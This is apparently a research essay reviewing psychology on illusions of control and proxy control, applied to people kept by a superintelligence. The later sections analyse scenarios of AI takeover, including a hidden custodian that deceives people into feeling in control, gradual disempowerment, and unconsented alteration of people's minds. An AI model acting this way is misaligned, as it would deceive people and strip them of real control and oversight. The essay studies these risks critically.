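In a 1994 critique, Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed the second premise, arguing that depressed people are often too negative rather than accurate. They thought some flattering self-views might be justified, for instance among students at elite universities. They found mixed evidence that illusions of control help people adjust, objected to the reliance on experiments with students, and concluded that nobody had convincingly shown a link between illusions and mental health.

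In *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, Taylor and Brown (1994) replied that their argument required only that healthy people be biased, not that depressed people be accurate. They are right, so later evidence against depressive realism, the claim that depressed people judge more accurately, does not undermine their argument. They also cited studies of cancer, heart disease and HIV in which illusions were associated with better adjustment outside the laboratory. They added that students at elite universities rate themselves above their peers at the same university.

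Taylor and Brown concede more in their reply on control. They say Colvin and Block had asked whether it helps people to believe they control things they cannot control at all. If it did, people who think they make the sun rise would be models of mental health. Taylor and Brown say their claim is about mild overestimates in areas where people do have some control, and that illusions may well do harm at extreme levels.

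This limit excludes the kind of case that provides their best experimental evidence. To show that illusions of control are helpful, they cite laboratory and hospital experiments in which the control was largely or entirely imaginary. If we accept those experiments as evidence, the theory has to cover people with no control, but if we exclude them, we lose most of the evidence that illusions cause better adjustment. Either way, the theory gives little reason to expect that someone with no control at all would do well for long by believing they had some.

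### Are people who flatter themselves happier?

Far more research has examined flattering self-views than false beliefs about control. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) pooled 299 samples with 126,916 people. Its search covered studies of people who overrated their abilities, compared themselves favourably with others, were too optimistic, scored high on narcissism or gave implausibly virtuous answers to questionnaires, but not studies of the illusion of control. By comparison, the experiments with shocks, the fake dial and the fake antidote involved 132 people in total.

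| How researchers measured adjustment | Link with self-enhancement | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| People's own reports of happiness or depression | 0.18 | 117,141 |
| Reports by friends, family or other observers | 0.12 | 4,760 |
| Later adjustment, allowing for earlier adjustment | 0.14 | 1,432 |

Self-enhancement accounts for only about 3% of the differences in self-reported wellbeing. The link was similar in the United States and East Asia, and among people going through illness, bereavement or other adversity.

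The main worry is that the same people rated both themselves and their happiness. Someone who habitually gives favourable answers will score high on both questionnaires, even if self-flattery has no effect on happiness. A habit that correlated at only 0.42 with each score would produce a correlation between them of 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.18, as large as the one Dufner and colleagues found in self-reports.

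The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes this criticism on the blog Replication Index. Reports by other people avoid the problem, but he argues that many studies using them measured self-enhancement badly. For example, they often used scales meant to catch people who exaggerate their virtues, and some high scorers really are unusually virtuous. Dufner and colleagues have a partial answer. In six studies where mental health experts judged people's adjustment, its correlation with self-enhancement was 0.25, though these studies had only 681 participants.

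Schimmack and Hyunji Kim tested the idea on 458 families, each consisting of a student and both parents. They estimated how far each person's ratings of their own personality were too favourable overall, and measured that person's wellbeing by what all three family members agreed on. They found no significant link between this self-enhancement and the shared measure of wellbeing. Self-enhancement was much more strongly associated with higher ratings of one's own wellbeing.

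That result may understate the benefit, because parents can't see everything their children feel. Self-reports probably overstate it. The true link between self-flattery and happiness is therefore probably small and could be close to zero. It is also weak evidence about control, since people can overrate their own charm or honesty without thinking that they can change what happens to them.

### What happens when an illusion meets failure?

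Nobody discovered that the antidote was fake because nobody took it, and Geer's participants saw the shocks get shorter as promised. Outside the laboratory, people act on their beliefs repeatedly, and how quickly they discover a mistake depends on the results of those actions.

Suppose a tenant is 90% sure that complaining to her landlord gets things repaired. If she is right, a complaint should lead to a repair 80% of the time. If she is wrong, repairs happen 30% of the time anyway. A failure is then more likely if complaining is useless (0.7) than if it works (0.2), so each failure should make her less confident. After three in a row, the odds that complaining works are

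(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.7)³ ≈ 0.21

So her confidence should have fallen from 90% to about 17%. But if the landlord made repairs 80% of the time whether or not she complained, failures would be just as common as she expected, and she would learn nothing from them. She could discover that complaining made no difference only by keeping quiet and seeing that repairs still came. A false belief in control is therefore easiest to maintain where things usually go well.

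Experimenters have seldom measured how people feel once they learn the truth. Telch and colleagues explained their experiment to the students only after the last questionnaire, so the results don't show whether the explanation made anyone feel foolish or angry. Wortman and Brehm's model would predict anger at first, then giving up if the person found no other way to regain control.

Some evidence suggests that large illusions leave people less able to cope with setbacks. Taylor and Brown cite three studies. Two looked at mothers' beliefs in their own effectiveness, and one of these examined susceptibility to learned helplessness. The third looked at ex-smokers' confidence that they could recover from a lapse. In all three, people with moderate illusions were better adjusted, but this advantage did not hold when the illusions were large.

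Seriously ill people seem to protect themselves by changing what they believe they can control. Many women with breast cancer believed they could stop it from coming back, even when it was likely to, and those who believed this were better adjusted. Taylor and Brown report that as an illness advances, patients' belief in control typically shifts from the disease to their symptoms and daily lives, and is still associated with good adjustment. Patients can often do something about pain or their daily routine, so the new belief is more accurate than the old one. This shift is possible only for people who still have something they can control.

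Other people may recognize a person's illusion before that person does. Replication Index lists two studies by Delroy Paulhus in which strangers met repeatedly in groups. At first, group members judged self-enhancers to be better adjusted than average (correlations of 0.36 and 0.35), but at later meetings they judged the self-enhancers to be slightly worse adjusted (−0.11 and −0.22).

### The cost in decisions

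An illusion of control can do the most damage when someone has to decide whether to act at all. Taylor and Brown's 1988 paper lists several risks, including persisting at a task that nobody could control, neglecting one's health and failing to prepare for a flood or earthquake. They suggest that one illusion may sometimes offset another. For example, a smoker who underestimates the risk of cancer might still cut down because they have an exaggerated sense of mastery. It is also unclear whether confident people waste more effort. In some experiments, people with high self-esteem persisted longer at insoluble tasks, while in others they were the quickest to stop once they had the chance.

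Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues looked for such harm among traders at investment banks in London in 2003. The traders watched a moving line on a screen and pressed keys that they were told might affect it, though none did. Traders who thought they had more control tended to earn less, and their managers rated their performance lower. This counts against the idea that the confidence such illusions bring is generally good for performance, at least in a job where results depend heavily on chance. It doesn't prove that the illusion cost the traders money, because a trader who is poor at analysing evidence might both misjudge the keys and trade badly.

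Illusions of control may do less damage because they weaken when people have a choice to make. Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney found in 1989 that people had only modest illusions of control while weighing up a decision, and much larger ones while carrying it out. This pattern would be sensible, since doubt is useful before people commit to a decision but often hinders them afterwards. But it protects people only if they stop to reconsider, and someone who already feels in control has less reason to.

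## Can control held by a powerful protector replace one's own?

In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, Bandura (1982) uses the term "proxy control" for cases in which people keep some influence over whoever acts for them, as a client does over a lawyer. People who have a powerful protector but no such influence are dependent and do not have proxy control.

A practical test of whether people still have control when a proxy acts for them is whether they can direct, correct or dismiss that proxy. Suppose two retired neighbours each have a niece who manages their money, pays the bills and usually agrees to requests. One man can also inspect the accounts, reverse a payment and give the job to somebody else, while the other has permanently signed over control of his money. As long as both nieces are kind, the men live in much the same way, and a request for a holiday may be equally likely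 to succeed. If the nieces stop being kind, only the man who kept his powers can do anything about it. Bandura makes a related distinction between control over outcomes and control over the social systems that determine those outcomes.

People often have some of these powers without the others. A patient under anaesthetic can't direct or correct her surgeon, but she agreed to the operation beforehand and could have gone elsewhere. The right to dismiss a doctor is of little use on an island with only one. People can't correct a mistake unless they notice it, which is hard if they know nothing about the work.

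### Influence, identification and acceptance

Proxy control is easy to confuse with two ways of feeling better about a situation without influencing it. In 1982 the psychologists Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder distinguished primary control, changing the world to suit oneself, from secondary control, adapting to the world as it is. They classed vicarious control, in which people identify with someone powerful and share in that person's strength, as secondary control.

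| | What a patient might do before surgery | Effect on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy control | Persuade the surgeon to try a less drastic procedure | The surgeon operates differently |
| Vicarious control | Take pride and comfort in having a famous surgeon | None |
| Secondary control through acceptance | Decide that a scar and a slow recovery are bearable | None |

Only proxy control gives the patient objective control. The others may still calm her, and acceptance may be the most sensible response to something nobody can change. But if she feels safe because her surgeon is famous, that feeling doesn't depend on whether the surgeon listens to her.

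### When people prefer to hand over control

Most experiments on control make it look more attractive than it often is, because participants only have to press a button. Bandura points out that control outside the laboratory can require years of learning, constant practice, and responsibility for whatever goes wrong. Company presidents have a lot of control, but they expect high pay and status in return for the burden.

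Bandura describes studies by Suzanne Miller and colleagues in which people could deal with a threat themselves or let somebody else do it. The researchers led some people to believe they were good at coping, and these people kept control. Those who believed they were less skilled readily gave it up and enjoyed the protection without the effort, while those who kept control did the work and worried about failing. This fits Miller's minimax hypothesis. However, people chose according to how skilled they thought they were, so someone with too little confidence might hand over a task they would have done better themselves.

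Jerry Burger argued that people avoid control when they fear being judged for how they use it, which suggests another benefit of giving it up. A frightened patient who lets her doctor choose the treatment gets the benefit of the doctor's knowledge, and may also blame herself less if the treatment fails. Some of the nursing-home residents who were glad to give up cooking simply no longer wanted to do it. These people gave up particular tasks but kept a say over much else. Observers also can't easily tell whether handing over control has helped, because, as Taylor observed in hospitals, a quiet patient may be content or helpless.

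Bandura warns that people who doubt their abilities rely on others to exercise control for them, so they get less practice and have even more reason to doubt themselves. Their security then depends on the competence and goodwill of the proxy. This is an argument about what should happen over time, not the result of an experiment that followed people who had handed over control. If it is right, people would also become worse at supervising the proxy, just as someone who has forgotten how to read accounts is unlikely to spot an accountant's mistakes.

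People may perform worse before they lose any skill. Bandura cites research by Ellen Langer in which people did worse at things they were good at after being given a subordinate role or a label that implied they were less competent. Just being around a very confident person could have the same effect. Bandura suspected that these conditions lowered people's belief in their own abilities, but the reason was still unclear.

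### Do powerless people look for a protector?

According to compensatory control theory, people are uncomfortable with the idea that events are random. When they feel less able to control events themselves, they become more inclined to believe that something else is in control, such as a government or a god. They may also see patterns where there are none. Believing that something else is in control is not proxy control, because the believer may have no influence over it.

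*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reported five studies supporting the theory. In the best-known experiment, participants described a recent pleasant event that they had controlled either completely or not at all. Those who recalled having no control then expressed a stronger belief in a God who controls events. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead, which suggested that participants wanted someone to be in control, not just religious comfort.

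In another experiment, lowering people's sense of control made them defend their political system more. Across 67 nations, people who felt less control over their lives more strongly favoured government control. The effect also seemed to work in reverse, as people who read a challenge to the usefulness of such external systems had a greater illusion of personal control. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God* describes later work by Kay and others suggesting that God and government can substitute for each other. People turned more to God when their government seemed unstable, and supported the government more after being told that God does not intervene.

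The experiment on belief in God had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that it had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size that later research suggested. They repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, with Kay as one of the team. Participants rated their belief in a controlling God from 1 to 7:

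| | Remembered having control | Remembered having none |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

The Dutch results were about five times more likely if the memory made no difference than if it strengthened belief, and the American results about eleven times more likely.

The memory task also failed to make people feel powerless. Participants who did it agreed that they had little control over the event they described, but they felt as much in control of their lives in general as the other participants did. Kay's team had argued in 2008 that such a check could miss the effect, because people who have just affirmed their belief in God have already restored their sense of control. That can't explain the new result, since belief in God had not risen.

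Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the events participants recalled were too pleasant and ordinary to threaten anyone. One American remembered feeling appreciated when a neighbour quietly paid for dinner. The replication therefore doesn't settle whether people who really feel powerless turn to God, but it removes much of the reason to trust the original experiment, which used the same task. It is also modest evidence that remembering a single unearned kindness doesn't make people feel they have lost control of their lives.

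Outside the experiment, Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a rank correlation of −0.14), while the Dutch showed no such link. The American result fits the theory, but the belief could equally come first, because people who think God decides what happens have reason to feel less in control themselves. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote, proposes a model of how compensatory control differs between cultures.

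The wider evidence for the theory is mixed. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies, found that reducing people's sense of control moderately increased their preference for order and structure (a correlation of 0.25). Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reanalysed the data, found signs that unpublished studies were missing, and lowered the estimate to about 0.19. In seven experiments of their own, they found no evidence that the usual ways of reducing people's sense of control worked. Preferring order is also different from wanting a protector. The replication by Hoogeveen and colleagues did not test the claims about government.

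### Does a strong state make up for having little control?

If a protective state could replace personal control, being short of money should weaken people's sense of control less in countries that look after the poor. Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies*, registered this prediction in advance and tested it with 12,779 people. Those who were short of money tended to feel less in control of their lives (an average correlation of −0.18). Contrary to the prediction, this link was stronger in societies with more generous welfare, better institutions and better working conditions.

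Countries with generous welfare also differ in many other ways, so this does not show that welfare makes poor people feel powerless. Hilbert and colleagues found that the link was weaker in societies with more traditional and collectivist values, where family and community may offer support that a state does not. They also note that people short of money in a poor country have fewer richer people to compare themselves with. Their lack of control may feel closer to universal helplessness, while a poor person in a rich country may wonder why everyone else is managing. Whatever the reason, the study does not support the idea that a capable protector keeps poor people from feeling powerless.

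A much larger study suggests that trusting a protector and feeling in control are separate benefits. *Beyond God and Government* (Nguyen, McPhetres and Deci, 2020) analysed surveys of 490,579 people in 104 countries between 1981 and 2014. People who felt they had more freedom and control over their lives were healthier, happier and more satisfied, even after allowing for religious belief and trust in government. Trust in government was also consistently linked to greater wellbeing. Religious belief was linked to better health in wealthy economies but worse health in poor ones.

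These results show that trust in government doesn't explain away the link between personal control and wellbeing, but not whether trust makes up for a lack of control. Researchers would have to test whether people who feel powerless are less unhappy when they trust their government, and this analysis estimated the links of control and trust with wellbeing separately. Happier people may also give more favourable answers about both themselves and their leaders.

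### What happens when people let an AI decide?

AI assistants let people hand over judgements they would once have made themselves or discussed with a friend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, and for users who left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

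Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write whole exchanges with a romantic interest and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked whether to shower or eat first.

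The classifications are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the AI's ratings matched a human's or differed by one level, but the scale had only four levels.

The study counted users as disempowered if their beliefs were inaccurate, or if their judgements or actions did not reflect their own values, rather than measuring their objective control. By this definition, someone who sends a message Claude wrote that they don't mean is disempowered, even though they could have written their own, but someone who happily lets Claude choose dinner is not. Users could direct, correct or dismiss Claude whenever they liked, so they nominally had proxy control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues from a mathematical model that freedom to ignore each piece of advice may not preserve control if following advice makes people more likely to follow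 it next time.

Sharma and colleagues also did not test whether users lost skills. They chose to count a lost skill as disempowerment only if people needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone with GPS, for example, doesn't need to navigate by the stars. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute Bandura's warning. Conversations in which users seemed dependent on Claude had more potential for disempowerment, but this may be because people who are already struggling rely on it more.

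Users often seemed to like handing over judgement. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect either a short-term preference that people would later regret or a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Some users did have regrets. About 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, showed signs that users had acted on Claude's words in a way that did not reflect their own values. Some who had sent messages Claude had drafted said things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never go back and say so.

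## What does the evidence predict for people kept by a superintelligence?

How far the evidence on control applies to people kept by a superintelligence depends on what the people and animals in the studies lost, how long they went without it, and whether whoever or whatever controlled their circumstances could respond to them.

### How well do the findings transfer?

Most experiments on helplessness took away control over something unpleasant, but a superintelligence that kept people would mostly give them good things. Free food sometimes slowed animals' learning but did not make them less willing to work, which fits Maier and Seligman's revised theory. People kept by a kind superintelligence are therefore unlikely to become passive like the dogs that lay still during electric shocks. They could still be unhappy, because the superintelligence would refuse some of the things they wanted,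 and losing control may itself hurt people who valued it.

The experiments also removed control over only one noise or one set of puzzles, whereas custody would affect a whole life. Nursing homes are a closer comparison, but their residents are old and often ill. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on a wider range of people who live without ordinary paid work. People who lose their jobs become less satisfied with life and their mental health worsens, and lost income explains only part of this. After plant closures in Denmark, workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite the country's strong welfare system.

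Most retirees, on the other hand, do well. In one study, about 70% showed little change in wellbeing when they stopped work. But 20–30% of retirees feel that they had no choice, and they report lower wellbeing than those who retired willingly, even after researchers allow for health and income. People can evidently live well without work, but losing control to a superintelligence that took power without asking would be more like being forced to retire than choosing to.

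The effect of permanence is harder to predict. Unemployment harms people more the longer it lasts, but retirement is usually permanent too. People accepted restrictions more readily when these seemed certain rather than only likely. Permanence may therefore hurt people who go on wanting what they have lost, but help others stop wanting it. The experiments were too short to show which response is more common.

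A custodian could also respond to distress, whereas the shock generator delivered the same current whether a dog was howling or calm. A custodian could notice that someone was miserable and change their circumstances, for example by warning them of events in advance, finding them tasks that needed effort, or giving back some control. The experiments show what certain conditions do to people and animals, but a custodian that cared about wellbeing could avoid the harmful ones.

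The same ability could also remove control in a way that no laboratory apparatus can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives an example in *Free to Optimize*. An AI wants someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that they will earn $999,750, so it hands them $250 and leaves. They seem to have made almost all the money themselves. But if the AI had foreseen them earning nothing, it would have given them the full million. If *w* is what it expects them to earn, then

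total = *w* + (1,000,000 − *w*) = 1,000,000

If the forecast is right, the total is the same however hard people are inclined to work. If the AI instead gave everyone a flat million dollars, the total would be 1,000,000 + *w*, and every dollar people earned would make them a dollar richer. The larger gift therefore leaves them with more control.

### Predictions for four kinds of custody

These predictions are for people who remember having control. The last column is a judgement about how closely the evidence matches each case.

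| Custody | Mood | Motivation | Self-esteem | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, without choices | Lower life satisfaction, with anger at first | Lower | Little change if everyone is in the same position | Moderate for mood and motivation, low for self-esteem |
| Open, with real control over daily life | Lower at first, then close to normal | Mostly normal where effort still matters | Little change | Moderate |
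| Hidden, with an illusion of control | Normal until people find out | Normal until people find out | Normal until people find out | Moderate in the short term, very low after that |
| Open, with a right to petition | Better than without choices, if requests often succeed | People ask for things instead of doing them | Lower for people whose requests count for less | Low |

### Open custody without choices

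In this arrangement, people know that the custodian decides where they live, when they eat and how they spend the day. Stroebel's monkeys became listless after losing their lever, and the Connecticut nurses thought that most residents declined after hearing that the staff would take care of everything. Neither study is strong alone, but research on forced job loss also found harm, in much larger samples.

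Life satisfaction might fall further than day-to-day mood. Chan and colleagues describe research in which unemployed people felt about as good from moment to moment as people with jobs, because they spent more time on leisure, but were much less satisfied with their lives. Leisure might not improve the mood of people without choices in the same way, because the custodian would choose that too.

People kept by a superintelligence would probably stop trying to influence its decisions, which would be sensible. They would be less likely to give up on things they could still affect. Helplessness spread from one task to another mainly in students who had tried and failed, and a superintelligence could avoid giving people tasks they were bound to fail.

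The prediction about self-esteem depends on whether people compare themselves with others who have more control. The experiments on universal helplessness were small and inconsistent, but research on unemployment offers some support for the role of comparison. In a British study, being out of work did less harm to people whose partner was also unemployed, or who lived in a household or region with more unemployment. In two European studies, unemployed people's wellbeing improved when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily lives hardly changed. Part of the harm apparently came from the expectation that they should be working. If a superintelligence did all the work, nobody would have reason to expect people to have jobs.

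### Open custody with real control over daily life

A custodian could keep all decisive power and still let people run their own households, friendships and projects. Most of the evidence suggests that this would be much better for them than having no such control. The Connecticut residents who heard about their own responsibility became livelier, and many seriously ill people stay well adjusted by focusing on things they can still influence instead of their disease. Care-home residents often ask for quite modest forms of control.

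Even a little purposeful activity may help. Chan and colleagues report that older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week do better than those who don't, though healthier people may be more likely to volunteer. But many people seem to want more than a pastime. In American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that such activities would not be enough if a superintelligence could do them better. His example is the Culture, a rich society run by superintelligent Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed", and invented roles won't meet that need. He offers no data, but volunteers do benefit more when they feel appreciated. One answer is that people need their friends and children for who they are, not for how well they do a job. But in *Gradual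 Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to supply companions with unlimited patience and affection. If people came to prefer those companions, they might need each other less.

The superintelligence would also have to let people's efforts make a difference. If it quietly corrected every mistake, the outcome would be the same whatever people did. Rats became more willing to work after being rewarded with food for hard work, but not after being rewarded for easy work. People might likewise need projects that are difficult and can fail.

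### Hidden custody

Max Tegmark's "protector god" scenario is a version of hidden custody. As *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it, the AI maximises happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

The experiments with the fake dial and the fake antidote suggest that people who wrongly believed they were in control would feel much as they do now, at least for a while. The custodian could also protect this illusion by making sure that things went well. But it would struggle to fake control over everyday matters, because people constantly test whether their actions make a difference, as when a cook changes the ingredients in a soup and tastes the result.

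The easiest way to maintain the illusion of control would be to give people real control over small things and limit the illusion to elections, wars and economic growth, where nobody can tell what their own actions contributed. A single voter couldn't distinguish an election that the custodian had already decided from any other. Hidden custody would then resemble open custody in which people control their daily lives, except that they would be spared knowing what they had lost.

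The main danger of giving people false control is that they might find out it is false. Wortman and Brehm's model predicts that they would get angry and then give up, and they might also wonder whether they had earned any of their past successes. None of the experiments on false control lasted long enough to show how people would react if they found out after relying on it for years.

Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do, in the same way that they want a real lover and not a convincing puppet. On this view, even a perfect deception would deprive them of something they want. A happiness questionnaire can't detect this loss, because deceived people would give the same answers as if they really were in control.

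### Custody with a right to petition

A right to petition gives people proxy control if asking changes what the custodian does. The custodian could still refuse their requests or withdraw the right. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, people who could both direct and replace the custodian would not be permanently disempowered, so the arrangement would no longer be custody.

The right might reassure even people who never used it, as the unpressed switch did in the noise experiments, but only if they trusted the custodian to keep honouring it. Support can shrink when a provider's circumstances change, as it did in the Gulf states. Gulf citizens had long relied on secure, well-paid government jobs, and public employees in Arab countries reported being happier than private ones. Chan and colleagues report that after oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities and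 often responded to public opposition with repression. A custodian might never run short of money, but if its priorities changed, people would have even less power to object than Gulf citizens had.

People kept by a superintelligence might ask it for more and do less for themselves. Users who let Claude make personal decisions for them tended to rate those conversations highly, so they may not have minded. But Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than the cases they studied. If Bandura is right that people lose practice when they rely on others to act for them, that loss would matter more for people kept by a superintelligence, because they would have less chance to change their minds about relying on it.

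Granting one person's request can also reduce somebody else's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this in small grid worlds. They trained an AI assistant to increase one user's influence over future events by moving boxes, while a bystander pursued other goals. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27–96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, even though it had no aim of harming the bystander.

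These simulated agents have no feelings, so the study is evidence only about control. But it suggests that a custodian could harm the people it ignored by helping those it listened to. The ignored people might then see their helplessness as personal and lose more self-esteem than they would if nobody had any influence.

### People who remember control and people who never had it

Older generations would have the most reason to be angry, but their anger might fade quickly. In Laurin's studies, people viewed some unwelcome changes more favourably within days after they took effect, though those changes were far smaller than losing control to a superintelligence. A lifetime of control might also make them more resilient, but the immunization experiments tested only brief losses of control.

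People born into custody would have no loss of freedom to resent and might never learn to feel ashamed of not working. But some benefits of control don't depend on remembering it. Babies enjoyed a mobile that they could turn, and infant monkeys with working levers grew bolder than their yoked partners. Children raised without choices might therefore be more timid and miss out on a good deal of pleasure, even with nothing to compare their lives to. This prediction deserves little confidence because it rests on a few small studies.

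Under a custodian, children who controlled their own daily lives might grow up much like children today, whose parents also provide for them and make the big decisions. Yudkowsky thinks parenting is the closest human example of care by someone much more capable. He notes that some heirs to enormous trust funds never achieve much because they have too little reason to try, though others achieve a lot. But children under a custodian could not expect to take over from it one day, as ordinary children expect to take over from their parents.

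### What writers on AI have expected

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a future in which people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well. Nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose, and people can use technology to change human nature at will. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* sets out the book's suggestions for giving life a point, which range from pleasure, art and quiet routines to sports and religious ritual. People could also create needs for others to meet. For example, one person might promise to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would do some good.

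Alexander finds that last idea gimmicky and doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift after years of training, there would be little left to compete over. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work, so a climber who falls really dies.

The book is a limited guide to life under a superintelligence's control, however. A review quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's page *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* points out that the book imagines an AI that does exactly what people ask. The people in it have no useful work, but they still have power. They could decide to set up a zone without the technology, whereas people kept by a superintelligence would need its permission.

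Kulveit and colleagues are much more pessimistic, although they also describe a future in which people remain rich. In what they call relative disempowerment, the economy booms and quality of life need not fall below today's, but people can no longer direct resources towards their own goals. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody feels worse off. They also warn of absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy. Entertainment and mood-lifting drugs might still be cheap when necessities were not, so people could feel content while their prospects got worse. Many competing AI systems could produce the same result as a single custodian.

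In Tegmark's scenarios, people's reactions depend on how the AI treats them. In Conn's summary, most people under a "benevolent dictator" approve of its rule, though everyone knows that it runs society and enforces strict rules. People under a "zookeeper" feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The scenarios are imagined, but the contrast is plausible because care-home residents' comfort with relying on staff also depends on how the staff treat them.

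Yudkowsky would prefer a superintelligence that did much less. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that people are happier when they steer their own lives, and imagines an AI that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background. The rules would be as stable as gravity, so people could learn them and use them for their own purposes. Surveys link happiness with feeling in control, though they show less clearly that control causes happiness. Schulz's nursing-home residents did better when they knew what to expect, which is some support for stable rules.

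These writers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether the AI would obey people and whether it would stay kind. They also disagree about whether a happy life is enough. Kulveit and Yudkowsky both think people can lose something important without missing it, and no psychological experiment could disprove that.

### Do most people already live without this control?

Alexander points out that most people never change society or do anything unique for humanity, and they don't seem to need to. This could also be an objection to worrying about custody. Chin and colleagues note that some writers go further and argue that humanity never had control to lose.

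The objection is largely right about mood. Someone's happiness probably depends far more on their home, work and friends than on their influence over history. But that is a reason to expect people to be happy only in kinds of custody that leave their daily life alone, not in those where somebody else decides when they go to bed.

The objection also does not account for the protection people have as a group because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A custodian would not depend on people at all. If there were a 1% chance each year that it stopped providing for them, and they could not make it start again, the chance that it provided for a whole century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. People might be happy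 in most of those years and still have a poor chance of a good future.

### Could the custodian simply make people happy?

A custodian might prevent distress by changing the brain directly. Some animal research supports this, since activating the prefrontal cortex during uncontrollable shocks protected male rats. Bostrom goes much further and imagines technology that could produce almost any feeling. As Alexander describes it, a walk in the woods could feel as joyful as the birth of a first child and as exciting as a great discovery.

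If a custodian could do this, the predictions in the table would no longer apply, because they are for people with ordinary human brains. People without any choices could then be blissfully happy, and the evidence in this field can't rule that out.

But changing how people feel would not give them control, and it could remove their motive for seeking it. A fake dial would be dangerous if it kept someone calm in poisonous gas. Similarly, people whose custodian had removed their capacity for distress might not object if it began to treat them badly.

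It also matters who decides. Someone who asks for relief from grief is using the control they have, as a patient does when asking for a painkiller. A custodian that altered people without asking would be imposing its own idea of a good life. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that AI designed to help people flourish risks becoming paternalistic unless people can decide for themselves what flourishing means. Once a custodian had changed what people wanted, their contentment would no longer be evidence that they would have agreed to the change.
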